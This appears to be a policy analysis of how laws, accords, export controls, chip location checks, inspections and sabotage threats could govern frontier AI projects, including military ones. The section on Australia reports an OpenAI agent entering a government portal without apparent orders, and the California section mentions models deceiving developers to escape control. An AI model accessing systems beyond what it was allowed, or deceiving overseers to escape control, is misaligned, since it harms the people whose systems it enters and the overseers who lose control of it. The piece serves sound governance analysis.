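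New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, but neither takes effect until 1 January 2027. New York's will apply to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so a company that left California would still be covered if it had customers in New York. Illinois goes further than the other two by requiring an annual independent audit, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. A developer's safety framework there must cover risks from internal use, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The audits don't start until January 2028, and the maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

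The EU has stronger powers. Its AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, with extra duties for models that could cause harm on a very large scale (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*). The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a threshold Astra would have passed on its second day of training. A developer that plans to sell such a model in the EU must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that it will cross the threshold, so the notice can arrive while the model is still in training. The developer must also test the model, reduce serious risks and protect the weights from theft.

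Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and make the developer restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $40 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.2 billion.

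But the Act mostly exempts research and development before a model reaches the market. If a San Francisco company used a model only to design the next one, the Commission would have almost no power over the company. A company that expected an intelligence explosion within months might give up its European sales for that long.

### Federal law and the White House accord

Prabhakar and colleagues note that the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. In May 2026 the Trump administration considered requiring government clearance before companies could release certain models, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. The president has since ruled out federal regulation. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models for national security risks, but only if their developers agree.

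No federal law overrides the state laws either. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). In December 2025 Trump signed an order that told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and made some broadband funding depend on whether a state had "onerous" ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes the lawyer Alan Butler, who argues that a president has no authority to cancel state laws. He seems right about the order itself, but pressure can change state laws without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had decided the lawsuits against the original.

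Congress could override the states, and the leading proposal to do so is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026. It would stop states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. An earlier draft by the same two would have made the largest developers hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft would have allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day and frozen state laws on AI development for three years.

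Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, opposes a freeze of that length. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, replied that different rules in every state are expensive, particularly for small businesses. His objection seems weaker against the frontier laws, which put most of their duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

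Trahan is now rewriting the bill so that stricter state laws would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. This would apply directly to an intelligence explosion, even if the company hadn't released anything. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes. Democrats will control both houses from January, but their 56 Senate seats will be four short of the 60 normally needed to force a vote, and Trump could veto the bill.

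For now, federal policy rests largely on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the government's new name for AI in general. Mascellino (2026) describes the accord as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September. They promised to monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge of oversight.

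Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't create a government-appointed auditor or require a single testing method. Companies can therefore choose their own auditors and how they are tested. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the signatories have agreed to hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards and aim for a first board review by 31 January 2027.

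A company can leave the accord or ignore it without breaking the law. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord may have some indirect legal force in California, where state law bars developers from making materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risks. If a signatory falsely claimed to have passed its audit, the state could probably fine it.

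### How military projects escape these rules

California's law excludes lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk, and New York's law has the same exclusion. American states generally can't regulate the federal government's own operations anyway, so a project at a national laboratory or on a military base would be beyond the reach of California, New York and Illinois.

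A private company that works for the Pentagon isn't automatically exempt from California's law, but the law doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If a contract prohibited the company from revealing a secret project to anyone without a clearance, the company might not have to send California its summary of internal risks. The federal government could therefore remove a project from California's oversight by signing a contract, without changing the project's owner, staff or chips.

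The EU's AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a company makes them. If a company also sold such a system to civilian customers, the civilian version would have to comply. The accord does not bind the armed forces, even morally, because only companies signed it with the president.

An American military project would still have to answer to Congress, which controls its money. For the most secret programmes, however, the defence secretary can limit information about them to the senior members of a few committees. Those members could object in private or try to cut the budget, but they would have trouble explaining their reasons to the public. A foreign government would have no legal means of finding out about the programme.

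### A government portal in Australia

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal. Australia is a customer of the leading companies and a close ally of the United States, but OpenAI's head office and main training site are elsewhere. In December 2025 the Australian government had decided to rely mostly on existing laws instead of passing a general AI act.

Unauthorised access to protected data is a crime in Australia even if the intruder is abroad. But prosecutors have to prove intent, which would be difficult if an AI agent did something nobody at OpenAI had ordered. They would also need American help to get evidence from the company's computers in the United States.

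California's reporting rules wouldn't have helped much. An intrusion counts as a critical safety incident only in a few cases, such as when it causes injury or when a model deceives its developer to escape control in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. The company then has 15 days to tell California, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if lives are in immediate danger. California can pass incident reports to federal and state bodies, but the law doesn't list foreign governments as recipients. A government in Australia's position therefore has to find the intrusion in its own records or rely on the company to report it voluntarily.

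Australia has some influence through its market. In February 2025 it banned DeepSeek's products from government devices, and it could do the same to OpenAI's. OpenAI also plans to build a large data centre in Sydney with the Australian firm NextDC, so the government could attach conditions to the permits. These threats might persuade OpenAI to control its agents better, but they couldn't make it stop a training run in Texas.

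### Export controls and checks on where chips are

A government can slow a foreign project by blocking chip sales to it. This works whether a company or an army runs the project, because both need the hardware. But it doesn't affect the government's own military or reveal what the foreign project is doing.

American policy on these sales has changed repeatedly. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later halted its shipments of H200s, the most powerful chip it was allowed to sell there. Based on ChinaTalk's estimate, the approved chips would have increased the computing power available to Chinese users by almost a third if all of them had been H200s.

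The Commerce Department also tried to close a gap in the rules on 16 November by issuing an interim rule on Chinese developers who rent restricted chips abroad. A week later it blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China, along with six other companies in Southeast Asia. Commerce had spent months on the case before the Justice Department took it over in late 2025, so the investigation took longer than the six to eight months by which Chinese models trail American ones.

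Location checks could make smuggling easier to detect. A trusted server sends a chip a coded question, and the chip replies using a secret key built into it. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip's greatest possible distance is

200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds / 2

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within two milliseconds is no more than 200 kilometres away. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would need at least 45 milliseconds. This timing check can't easily distinguish a chip in Singapore from one in the data centres in Johor, just across the Malaysian border. It also doesn't identify who is using the chip, so it can't detect a Chinese company renting one in a permitted location.

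Nvidia announced in November that it would require some overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips are. Members of Congress want to go further and have proposed adding several chip bills to the annual defence act. One would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them.

### Inspection by treaty and talks with China

Inspectors could observe things that export controls can't reveal, but only if a state let them in. Under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, inspectors check that countries without nuclear weapons don't divert material to make them, but the five recognised nuclear powers can keep their weapons sites closed. An AI treaty with the same exemption would leave out the military projects that other countries fear most. American and Soviet inspectors did visit each other's missile bases under a 1987 treaty that banned a whole class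 of missiles, but the two countries took about six years to negotiate it.

For AI, inspectors would need to check what chips compute without learning the owner's secrets. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips regularly record a fingerprint of the model they are training. Inspectors would pick chips at random and repeat small parts of the declared work on trusted computers to see whether the fingerprints match. If a fraction f of the chips took part in a forbidden run, the chance that a sample of n chips would include at least one of them is

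1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If the inspectors sampled 50 chips, they would have a 99.5% chance of catching a run that used 10% of the chips, but only a 39% chance if it used 1%. They could take a larger sample, but it couldn't include chips at a site they don't know about.

The United States and China are a long way from an agreement of this kind. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but they set up no way to check compliance. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to create a channel for reporting incidents. The channel could keep one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. The arrangement could also reach a military project, because the governments taking part command the armies. But each side decides what to tell the other, and neither has to let the other verify it.

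### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Some strategists expect rival states to protect themselves without an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's project before letting that rival gain the means to dominate it. If every state expects this, none has much reason to seek sole control of superintelligence. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

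In their account, sabotage would start with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run. If these failed, a state could attack power stations or data centres. They recommend building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and telling rivals clearly what would provoke an attack.

A simple calculation shows when the threat is believable. Let p be the chance that the leader would otherwise come to dominate its rival, s the share of that chance an attack would remove, L the rival's loss if the leader succeeded, and C the expected cost of attacking, including retaliation. The rival gains from an attack if

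p × s × L > C

Suppose L is 100, C is 10, p is 50% and s is 40%. Then p × s × L is 20, which is more than C, so an attack makes sense. If the attack would remove only a tenth of the danger, s is 10% and the product falls to 5, which is less than C, so the rival would do better to hold back.

A rival would struggle to estimate p. METR needed 11 weeks inside Anthropic to estimate how much the company's progress had sped up, and a foreign spy would have less access and worse data. A state that guessed too high could start a war over a project that was no threat, much as the United States raced to beat a German bomb that didn't exist. If it guessed too low, it might wait until the leader could defend itself.

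The share s may also be small. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel reportedly created, damaged around 1,000 Iranian centrifuges in about 2009 and 2010, and Iran replaced them within months. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq began a much larger secret weapons programme. An AI project can also keep copies of its model in other places. If an attacker has an 80% chance of disabling any one site, it has the same chance of stopping a project with a single site. If the project is spread over 12 sites, the chance of disabling them all is

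0.8¹² ≈ 7%

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to prefer cyberattacks that nobody can trace with certainty, which would keep C low. But a secret attack does little to warn others, and the victim might retaliate against the wrong country. If the attacker had to bomb data centres in a country with nuclear weapons, C could include the loss of the attacker's own cities. The leader might then decide the threat was a bluff and carry on.

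Data centres are already targets in war. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain, according to Amazon. The strikes show that a weaker country can damage such buildings with fairly cheap weapons, though these buildings ran ordinary cloud services, so the strikes aren't evidence that Iran wanted to stop an AI project. Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions, and a leading project with spare sites could do the same.

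### What happens if compute spreads out

Several of these tools work best while a leading project needs a few enormous sites. Legal thresholds based on compute would weaken quite soon if it no longer needed them. If algorithms keep cutting the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, then in just under two years a developer could train a model as good as Astra with less than 10²⁶ operations. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year but can only recommend changes.

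| Tool | Can it reach a military project? | Effect of smaller or more scattered computing |
|---|---|---|
| State and EU laws on large models | Hardly at all | Capable models could fall below the thresholds |
| Export controls | Yes, if the project is foreign and needs imported chips | Old or smuggled chips might be enough |
| Location checks | Only through chips that have them | Inspectors would have more small owners to follow, and unregistered chips would matter more |
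| Treaty inspections | Yes, if the state agrees | Inspectors could miss small sites |
| US–China dialogue | Yes, if the governments choose to discuss it | Little direct effect, though promises would be harder to verify |
| Sabotage | Yes | An attacker would have to find and hit many more targets |

Whistleblower protection and the EU's control of its own market don't depend on compute. But an automated company would have few employees left to speak up, and a military programme has no European customers to lose.
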